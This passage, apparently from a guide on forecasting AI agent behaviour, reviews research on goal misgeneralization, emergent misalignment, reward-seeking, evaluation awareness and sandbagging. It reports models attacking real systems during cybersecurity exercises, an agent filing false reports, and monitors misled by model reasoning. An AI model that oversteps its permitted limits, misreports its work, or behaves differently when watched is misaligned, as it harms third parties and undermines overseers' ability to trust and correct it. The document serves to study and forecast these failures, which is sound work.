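The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies on the way to a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained an agent with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but often missed the coin. Running to the right had earned the same reward in training as collecting the coin, and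 the agent had learned to run to the right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skill in the new setting but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found a simple remedy. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had similarly found fewer failures when they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. The agents learned to look for the coin once running to the end no longer always earned the reward.

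Another agent learned the intended goal without varied rewards. In *CoinRun* (2023), it trained with the coin always on the right, then continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no information about rewards. This agent saw the new kind of level, as the payment agent could see archived requests that nobody has graded, so its success is not evidence that an agent would find the right goal in a setting it had never encountered.

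### Predicting goals from the order of training

Large AI models go through several stages of training, and each may reward something different. Brown and Young (2026) tested whether an agent's training history predicts its later goals in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 small agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first.

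The agents' choices were fairly coherent, although the training didn't require this. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90 percent of withheld pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than color, and goals from the first stage persisted through the second.

To predict these choices from the training history alone, Brown and Young simulated how training changes the value *v* that an agent gives an object. The value is the sum of one number for the object's color and one for its shape. When only that object is present, the agent reaches it with probability

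*P* = e^*v* ÷ (1 + e^*v*)

Simulated training raises the rewarded object's value to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2, the values of color and shape change equally fast, and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross gives red and crosses a value of 1 each. If the next stage rewards a red ring, the ring already has a value of 1 because it is red. Training adds the missing 1, half to each feature, so red rises to 1.5 and rings to 0.5, while crosses stay at 1. If the agent then meets a blue cross and a blue ring, it will choose the cross in about 62 percent of the cases where it reaches either one, although the latest training rewarded only rings.

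The full method also allows some features to learn faster than others, and training on one feature to change the value of another. It uses the same 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted them only to agents with one stage of training, the method still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, but one that used both stages and ignored their order did almost as well as the full method, so what an agent had trained on mattered more than the order of training.

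These are toy agents with one network design in one kind of maze, and nobody can yet describe a language model's training as a short list of colors and shapes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a final round of safety training replaces whatever came before it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A small amount of later training can also change a model's behavior far outside the trained task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose replies contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave none.

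In one control for this experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and training on the same kind of code did not have this effect. In another version, the training code was flawed only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present, so tests without it would have found little wrong.

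Inspecting the training examples may not reveal the problem either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied habits that Google's Gemini picks up when it is trained to imitate example replies, such as confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the replies removed these habits, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not. Engels and Nanda conclude that the habits come largely from the model that wrote the examples. If the payment agent learned from another model's replies, its developer could delete every false report from them and still pass on the habit of false reporting.

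### Models that side with their grader

For a language model, the closest equivalent to the end of the CoinRun level is a high score from the automated grader used in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues high scores behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about their grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on these beliefs.

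The researchers had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. They trained one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies the same coding tasks. If each copy uses the style that the grader rewards in its documents, the model is reward-seeking.

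The documents had to describe two opposing preferences because a model that learns only one can infer the other from it. In early trials, a model that had learned that EU law required a certain style concluded that OpenAI's leadership must want it too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, where a model might disbelieve them or realize it was being tested.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, since it had learned its role least well of the three.

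They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during the run.

The researchers also tested whether the model would break a promise, a more serious matter than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents described either the grader or the leadership as valuing honesty, and the other as valuing completed tasks. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

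| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completed tasks | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded completed tasks, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high for the late checkpoint and about twice as high for the early one. The late checkpoint had also broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any of the documents, which suggests that it already acted as though only completion counted. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task about falsifying regulatory reports.

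Training a model to cheat on tests seems to make its behavior depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Those beliefs changed coding style by an average of 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the figure rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results come from coding-related tasks, and the o3 checkpoints were never a finished product. Reward-seeking rose clearly in two of the four main sets of tasks, but the evidence was mixed in the other two. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This was one course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but a forecaster can't assume that every model trained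 this way becomes reward-seeking.

### What training selects

Reinforcement learning can spread a habit that the reward never mentions. Let *p* be the probability of a reply before a training update and *p*′ its probability afterwards, and let *w* = *p*′ ÷ *p*. Score each reply *s* = 1 if it shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the habit's share = Σ*p*′*s* − Σ*ps* = Σ*p*(*w* − 1)*s*

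The average of *w*, weighted by *p*, is 1, so the right-hand side is the covariance between *w* and *s*. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose 10 percent of an agent's replies claim that it ran a check it never ran, and an update makes those replies 1.2 times as likely because the grader gives higher scores to short answers and these happen to be short. The share of replies with false claims rises to 12 percent, although the grader didn't reward the false claims themselves.

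*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation to track such habits. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, the reward depended only on the quality of the action. Traits spread if they happened to accompany high-quality actions and became rarer if they accompanied low-quality ones. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* offers the hypothesis that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. But varied training made the CoinRun agents learn the intended goal, so whether variety helps or harms may depend on whether the unwanted goal fails in any of the new environments. Running to the end of the level failed in some, but a model that correctly guesses what its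 grader rewards would succeed in every environment.

The Price equation tracks habits, while the payment company wants to know about goals. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, note that people have predicted very different goals for advanced AI. Some expect it to pursue reward for its own sake, some expect a patchwork of habits that depend on context, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. In training, each of these would produce behavior that earns high reward. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore combine how strongly training selects a pattern of thinking with how likely the pattern was to begin with. They work much like the evidence and the prior in a Bayesian calculation, and an invented example shows how:

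odds after training = odds before training × (relative growth per update)^(number of updates)

If reward-seeking starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 against a competing goal and grows 1 percent faster per update, the odds are about 2 to 1 in its favor after 1,000 updates. If both goals earn the same reward, they grow equally fast and the odds stay at 1 to 10,000. Selection can overcome very unfavorable starting odds, but only for a goal that earns more reward than its competitor.

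Researchers disagree about what determines which of these goals a model learns. One possibility is that training favors the simpler goal. "Do what the grader rewards" is a single rule, while serving users may require a different rule for each job. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still become dominant if training is varied enough. But what counts as simple depends on the learner. Brown and Young's agents generalized by shape more than by color because of their type of network, and nobody has a comparable ranking of which goals are simpler for a language model.

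Those who put more weight on selection point out that reward-seeking is one of several similar motivations. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, these motivations all lead to the best possible performance in training, and there is no particular reason to expect reward-seeking to emerge rather than one of the others. For example, an agent might seek its grader's approval because approval protects it from retraining. It would behave like a reward-seeker until nobody could retrain it.

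A third view emphasizes the characters, or personas, that a model learned to imitate from human text. In the persona selection model, as Engels and Nanda summarize it, training moves the model toward the sort of assistant that would produce the training examples. This fits the insecure-code experiment well. An assistant that slips security flaws into someone's program is probably malicious in other ways, while one that writes them for a security class is not. On this view, the model's initial tendencies matter a great deal, because reward can reinforce only what a model already tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes that argument, and *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, shows how tendencies that are already common can crowd out the rest.

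The three views are compatible, and the evidence supports a mixture. The o3 result is hard to explain without selection, because the same model became more reward-seeking as training went on. The insecure-code result is hard to explain without something like personas. All three views may also omit something important. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original post, acknowledges that this model leaves out how an AI's motivations change when it reflects on them. The payment company can't use these theories to calculate how likely its own agent is to be a reward-seeker, but they give it reason to put that probability above zero, and to raise it if the developer trained the agent heavily on automatically graded tasks.

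### Two goals for the payment agent

Suppose the company considers only two goals, serving the user and satisfying the checker. In supervised coding, the agent made 20 false reports per 10,000 tasks, or 0.2 percent, and both goals predict that rate wherever the agent expects somebody to check. If the agent believes that nobody will, the rates are 0.2 percent for serving the user and 30 percent for satisfying the checker, because skipping a lookup saves work and no longer costs anything. (The 30 percent, like the rest of the example, is invented, and the calculation ignores differences in task length and timeouts.)

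The low rate of 0.8 percent in unattended data cleaning doesn't settle which goal the agent will pursue, because the company graded the logs afterwards and the agent may have expected it to.

If the company gives the two goals weights of 90 and 10 percent, its forecast for unchecked payment work is

0.90 × 0.2% + 0.10 × 30% = 3.2%

At 10,000 tasks a month, the company would almost certainly get either about 20 false reports or about 3,000, rather than the average of 318 (3.2 percent). As with GLUE, the spread is more informative than the average. The average may be useful for working out expected costs, but a complaints desk staffed for 318 reports would be far too large or far too small.

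Now suppose the agent does ten tasks that it believes nobody will check, the company secretly reads the logs, and all ten reports are true. An agent that serves the user would achieve this with probability 0.998¹⁰, or 98 percent. One that only satisfies the checker would do so with probability 0.70¹⁰, or 2.8 percent. By Bayes' rule, the new weight on satisfying the checker is

(0.10 × 0.028) ÷ (0.10 × 0.028 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.3%

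and the forecast falls to about 0.3 percent.

Ten tasks can shift the weights this much only because the goals would lead to such different rates of false reports. If the goal of satisfying the checker led to false reports on 3 percent of unchecked tasks instead of 30, ten tasks without a false report would lower that goal's weight only from 10 to about 8 percent.

The weights of 90 and 10 are a judgment, so the company should see how much depends on them:

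| Initial weight on satisfying the checker | Forecast before the test | Forecast after ten clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 9.1% | 0.6% |

The test narrows the gap between the estimates of two people who disagree about the theories from as much as a factor of 18 to less than a factor of three. Arguing about simplicity and personas would probably narrow it less.

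All of this requires the agent to believe that nobody will check. If it suspects a check, it will file clean reports under either goal, so the weights stay at 90 and 10 and the forecast remains 3.2 percent. Suppose the company thinks there is an even chance that the agent saw through the test. Ten clean tasks then lower the forecast to 1.81 percent, and a hundred lower it only to 1.77, because the extra 90 tasks provide almost no evidence about whether the agent was fooled. The company would do better to make the test more convincing or to use one that doesn't require deception.

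### Tests that separate the goals

To find an informative test, the company can write down what each goal predicts in several situations before running any of them.

| Situation | Serving the user | Satisfying the checker |
|---|---|---|
| More payment tasks with the usual log review | 0.2% false reports | 0.2% false reports |
| The same tasks, with a notice that nobody will read the logs | 0.2% false reports | 30% false reports |
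| A clerk asks the agent not to repeat a lookup, but the checker awards a point for each one | Skips the lookup | Repeats the lookup |

The first row is like thirty more years of river flow, because no result could change the weights. The notice in the second row should separate the goals if the agent believes it. The test in the third row is equivalent to moving the coin. It works even when the agent knows that somebody is checking, because the checker and the user now want different things.

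Each of the informative tests has a weakness. A notice that nobody will read the logs could also suggest that the job is unimportant, which might make even an agent that serves the user less careful. The company can reduce this problem by having the clerk stress in both versions that the account number must be right, so only the chance of a check differs. It should also write some versions of the third test in which the clerk wants the extra lookup and the checker penalizes it. Otherwise, an agent that tends to repeat lookups would look like one that satisfies the checker.

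A capable model may also recognize the conflict as a test. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that chose the user's preference because they thought graders would reward this choice. Such a model passes because it seeks the graders' reward, which is the motive the test is meant to detect. Training the model on documents that change its beliefs partly avoids this problem, but a company that rents its agent may be unable to do so, and the trained copy differs somewhat from the agent the company plans to use.

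The agent's written reasoning is useful but incomplete further evidence. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of their transcripts but chose actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. They must therefore have chosen at least some of those actions without mentioning the grader.

Software can run many such comparisons. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a program that checks whether a model deliberately underperforms when it knows it is being evaluated. The program generates 20 tasks and runs each one with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation. Another model rates the skill of the replies from 0 to 10, and the program flags any kind of task in which the label lowers the average rating by more than 1.5 points. Steinhardt's research group plans to train a model to find the kinds of task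 with the largest gaps.

The payment company could run 20 archived requests with and without a note that an auditor will read the log. An agent that aims to serve the user should make practically no false reports in either version, while one that aims to satisfy the checker should make about six when the note is missing. But removing the note doesn't convince the agent that it is unobserved, and an agent that always suspects a hidden grader would behave the same in both versions and look as though it served the user. How far any of these results can be trusted therefore depends partly on whether models can tell tests from real work.

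### A goal missing from the list

Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the goals the forecaster has listed. A goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero after any number of tests, even if it is the goal the model pursues.

Suppose the agent has learned to avoid complaints. The ten test requests came from the company's own engineers, who never complain, so the agent had no reason to lie and all ten reports were true. In the real job, impatient clerks complain whenever a change is late, and the agent reassures them with false claims on 20 percent of tasks. The company left this goal out of its forecast, so it predicts false claims on only 0.3 percent of tasks. If it had moved 5 percent of the weight from serving the user to avoiding complaints, the ten true reports would have barely changed that weight, and the forecast would have been 1.4 percent.

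Published lists can suggest more candidate goals. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* includes high scores, things that merely correlated with high scores in training (such as knowledge or resources), and goals left over from learning to predict internet text. The false reports may suggest others. If most of the agent's 18 false reports in the replay answered messages marked "urgent", the company should add avoiding complaints to the list. The agent may also have no single goal. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so an agent could satisfy the checker when it writes code and serve the user when it answers emails.

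Even a long list of goals may be incomplete. The company could assign a 5 percent probability to goals that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't know what rate of false reports they would produce. If it assumes the worst, that every report would be false, these goals alone add 5 percentage points to the forecast and outweigh everything the tests have shown. The forecast is more informative if it states the two parts separately. The rate is about 0.3 percent if the agent has one of the two listed goals, and there is a 5 percent chance that it has neither, in which case the rate could be anything. To guard against that second case, the company has to rely on limits that hold whatever the agent's goal is, such as a login that cannot release payments.

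## Check whether testing distorts what is measured

Even if the payment company counts every false report correctly, its test results can be misleading. The test tasks may differ systematically from the real ones, a problem hydrologists also have with where river gauges are placed. The agent may also behave differently because it thinks it is being tested. Hydrologists don't have this second problem, since a gauge barely changes how the water flows.

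### Where people put gauges

*Assessing placement bias of the global river gauge network* (Krabbenhoft, Allen and colleagues, 2022) compared the locations of 32,091 gauges with a map of nearly 3 million river segments. It checked whether the gauged segments resembled the whole network on 13 attributes, such as climate, size and the number of people living nearby.

Their measure of bias was the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values in one group would have to shift to match those in the other. Suppose three gauged rivers flow on 100, 100 and 70 percent of days, while three rivers that represent the whole network flow on 100, 60 and 20 percent. Matching them in order takes shifts of 0, 40 and 50 points, so the distance is 30 points. (These numbers are invented.)

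Gauges are disproportionately on large rivers that flow all year, have dams and drain populated land. There are too few on small streams, on rivers that dry up, in protected areas and in very hot or cold regions. The distance was 0.49 for regulation by dams and 0.13 for protected land, so the network is much less representative for dams than for protected land. The bias for small streams and rivers that dry up is probably larger than published, because the map leaves out basins smaller than 25 square kilometers.

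This affects how far hydrologists can trust their hold-out tests. Suppose a method's average error is 20 percent on rivers that flow all year and 60 percent on rivers that dry up. If nine in ten gauged rivers flow all year, the average error in a hold-out test will be 24 percent. But if only half of all rivers flow all year, the average error across the network is 40 percent. A hydrologist can correct for this by giving more weight to gauges on rivers that dry up, but only if she has a few of them.

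Krabbenhoft and colleagues also simulated adding a gauge to each ungauged river segment in turn to find where it would reduce the bias most. Another gauge on a river as large as the Nile would hardly help, while gauges in dry regions would help a lot. The Himalayas were a low priority because steep mountain rivers are already well covered worldwide, even though the region's rivers matter greatly for water supply. An evaluator deciding what to test next also has to consider both coverage and harm, because the least represented task may not be the one where a failure would do the most harm.

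### The tasks evaluators leave out

AI evaluators have reasons to prefer short tasks with known answers, which take little work to set up and are easy to grade. Tasks that run for a day, involve several agents or have no solution take more work to set up and are harder to grade. It is an inference that this biases evaluations in the way gauges are biased, but *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a gap of this kind at Anthropic. Before those incidents, the company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. It is now adding tasks that are impossible as specified, runs of thousands of turns and settings with several agents.

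Impossible tasks are especially easy to leave out of a test set, because an evaluator may remove them as faulty. In the payment replay, 60 of the 3,000 archived requests hit a bank lookup that timed out, and all 18 false reports came from those 60. If an engineer had discarded the 60 as broken tests, the company would have measured a false-report rate of zero. The company should therefore count the tasks it excludes and grade them too.

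### Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, correct or not, that it is being tested. A model may be able to tell a test from real use without mentioning it, and may mention it without behaving differently. Researchers have separately measured whether models can tell the difference, whether they mention it, and whether their behavior changes.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing. Both models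 and people did better on agents' work than on chats, so a test of a payment agent may be easier to detect than a test of a chatbot.

Asking a model whether it is being tested, though, prompts it to consider a question it may never consider in deployment. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for awareness in six open models without asking. They built a detector from the average difference in a model's internal activity between paired prompts, using 16 pairs that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At its best layer, the detector scored above 0.7 for every model at separating real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark. Real chats and benchmark questions also differ in style and subject, so the detector may be responding partly to those differences.

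The models rarely wrote about being tested. A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies to the honesty questions. The internal signal also didn't predict which replies would mention a test, since the correlation never exceeded 0.19. However, when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal, several models mentioned tests more often. A forecaster who doesn't find the word "test" in an agent's reasoning has therefore learned little about whether the agent could tell it was being tested.

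A forecast depends most on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, before and after training models to reason about a written policy against such actions. Across 26 evaluations, the training reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an alignment test, and the researchers showed experimentally that covert actions became rarer with this awareness and more common without it. They could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

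An invented example shows how large the effect on a forecast could be. Suppose an agent acts covertly on 0.2 percent of tasks when it suspects a test and on 2 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of evaluation tasks but in only 5 percent of real ones, then

rate in the evaluation = 0.90 × 0.2% + 0.10 × 2% = 0.38%

rate in real use = 0.05 × 0.2% + 0.95 × 2% = 1.91%

The evaluation rate is too low by a factor of five, although the agent's habits are the same in both places.

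By 2026, models recognized evaluations often enough to make some tests unusable. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, left GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because it recognized the simulation too often. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Claude models partly because it more often raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning.

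Evaluation awareness can also make behavior worse. In simulations that Anthropic built after its incidents, models took severely harmful actions only when they concluded that something about the situation was fake. A model that believes its behavior is being checked has a reason to be careful, but it may see no reason if it simply believes the situation isn't real. Both beliefs count as evaluation awareness, so a forecaster can't assume that a test always makes a model look better than it is.

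### When the supposed test was real

In 2026, several models attacked real systems during exercises meant to be simulations. Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional company. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to inspect it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to the fictional company's. An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it identified its surroundings as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon its exercise, but a fault in the testing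 software prevented it. It then broke into a third party's machine.

The same mistake occurred at more than one company. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI's testing partner Irregular found that OpenAI models with accidental internet access had broken into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company.

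Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). It wrote that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

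The company found that Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence out of context. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labeled evidence as real after only about 1 percent of its actions.

The researchers also returned to key moments in the incidents, changed what the model saw and let it continue. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, they gave it stronger evidence that the situation was real. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs with or without the stronger evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route.

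Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of information. It already described the company as real but assumed it had permission to attack. The table shows how often it took any action against the company when the researchers added a cue.

| Added information | Runs with any action against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
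| An operator's instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

A forecaster who varied only the signs that the situation was real would have concluded that nothing affects this model's behavior, and would have missed the effect of permission.

In the UK institute's case, by contrast, the internet access was deliberate. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing what models could do with open internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

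Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed that run in a simulation. When a task grows too long for a model to process at once, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The researchers edited that summary to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. That is 12 percent, but with so few samples the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent.

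These were continuations of an attack already under way, so they don't show how often Mythos 5 would start one. Anthropic found that a reminder of the permitted targets stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns after reading it.

### What earlier tests had led people to expect

Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 was capable of misbehavior this serious. The company had trained two versions of the model, one of them on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded behavior was to accept failure. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers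 leaving out the tasks a mistake.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The tendency was therefore measurable once somebody tested the right conditions. However, these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehavior and the models correctly believed that the environment was simulated.

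Even a test of a closely related tendency can be misleading. Anthropic also scored how readily its models reasoned their way around rules and inconvenient evidence in 12 stressful scenarios. Opus 4.6 did worse than Mythos 5 on that test, but took severely harmful actions in only 21 percent of runs of the simulated exercise.

The institute's earlier work gave no warning of the July incident either. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. The incident doesn't contradict that result, which concerned earlier models in a different job, but it shows that a clean result in one regime can reveal little about behavior in another, even when the same organization runs both tests.

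### A model's judgment as a forecast

Asking a model whether an action is wrong is not a reliable way to predict whether it will take that action. The payment agent might say that reporting a check it hadn't made would be wrong, and still report one. In the UK experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues paused the replayed task and asked Mythos 5 whether continuing would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise. It said yes more often as they made more edits to the summary, and more than half the time after about four edits, but the attack rate didn't change. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked.

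The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7's answers also depended on the question. The model answered yes 75 percent of the time when asked whether it had authorization, but when asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, it acknowledged every time that the authorization did not cover one.

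Strictly speaking, "this would be harmful" is a judgment about an action, not a prediction that the model won't take it. A person can know that speeding is dangerous and still speed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not test this explanation.

The payment agent's answer is informative only if agents with different goals would answer differently. Suppose an agent serving the user would disown false reports 99 percent of the time, and an agent satisfying the checker would do so 98 percent of the time. In the earlier two-goal calculation, the right answer would lower the weight on satisfying the checker only from 10 to 9.9 percent. The company learns more from what the agent does on a few tasks the agent believes are real.

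An agent's answers may still be useful as a warning. If it says that it is fine to report a check it never made, the company should take that seriously. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even if the model said the situation was simulated, because some models say this in real use too. Such misconduct is a good reason to investigate, but evaluators can't assume that it happens at the same rate in real work.

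### Checks for the payment agent

The company can run the same archived requests with different cues about whether the work is real. Everything stays in the sandbox, so the agent can't affect an actual payment. Suppose it makes three versions of its 3,000 requests, with these invented results:

| Version | False reports | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| With a header announcing a safety test | 6 | 20 |
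| Unchanged | 18 | 60 |
| With the rest of that day's emails and normal delays in the tools | 27 | 90 |

The difference between 6 and 27 is much too large to be chance, so the agent responds to how real the work looks. The difference between 18 and 27 could easily be chance. When the company tests realism, it should change nothing else, because extra emails that mention an angry supplier might affect the agent for other reasons. It should also test the effect of information about permission, since Opus 4.7 responded to that and not to signs that the situation was real.

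Equal rates in all versions would not rule out distortion, because the agent may have recognized every version as a test. A developer with access to the model's internal activity could look for signs of such recognition, but Heidari and colleagues' detectors were far from perfect. A company that rents its agent doesn't have that access.

Comparing test results with real use can help show which version of the test to believe. In unattended data cleaning, the real rate is 80 per 10,000. If the company gives archived cleaning tasks the same three treatments and gets 25, 55 and 78 per 10,000, with 78 from the most realistic version, then that version is the best guide, at least for cleaning. The agent could still react differently to a payment database, which may look more like a trap than a spreadsheet does.

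The comparison also depends on monitoring that catches what happens in real use. Anthropic's search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident, which Anthropic found later. One of its monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it couldn't, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. But hiding the reasoning made OpenAI's replay forecasts somewhat less accurate, so the company should grade a sample of logs with and without the reasoning and read the cases where the grades differ.

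If results depend on the cues, the company should widen its forecast. With chance alone taken into account, the rate could be from about 36 to 95 for the unchanged requests and from about 59 to 131 for the most realistic ones, so a range of 36 to 131 covers both. The real job will look more real than either version. If that raised the rate by another factor of 1.5, as the added emails and delays did, the upper end would be about 200. That last step is a judgment that could be wrong in either direction, since some models become more careful when they believe their actions have consequences.

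The wider range accounts only for the distortion that these cues revealed in these requests, not for what the agent does when a clerk asks for something impossible, such as verifying an account at a bank that the lookup service doesn't cover. If the archive has no such requests, the company has to write some and count the false reports separately.

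## Measure a little, state the error and decide

The payment company's forecast now runs from 36 to perhaps 200 false reports per 10,000 tasks, with a best guess of 90 from the most realistic test. More work in the sandbox won't narrow this range much, because the archive has no requests that clerks wrote for an agent. Letting the agent do a small part of the real job would produce such requests. Hydrologists can do something similar at an ungauged river by measuring the flow a few times.

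### What a few measurements are worth

Seibert and Beven (2009), in *Gauging the ungauged basin*, tested how much such visits improve a prediction. They treated 11 gauged basins in central Sweden as if they had no records. For each basin, they ran the HBV model with 10,000 random parameter sets. They then revealed the flow on between 1 and 256 days of one year, kept the 100 sets that came closest on those days, and used a weighted average of the 100 to predict ten years of flow. For each number of days, they repeated this with 100 random selections of days.

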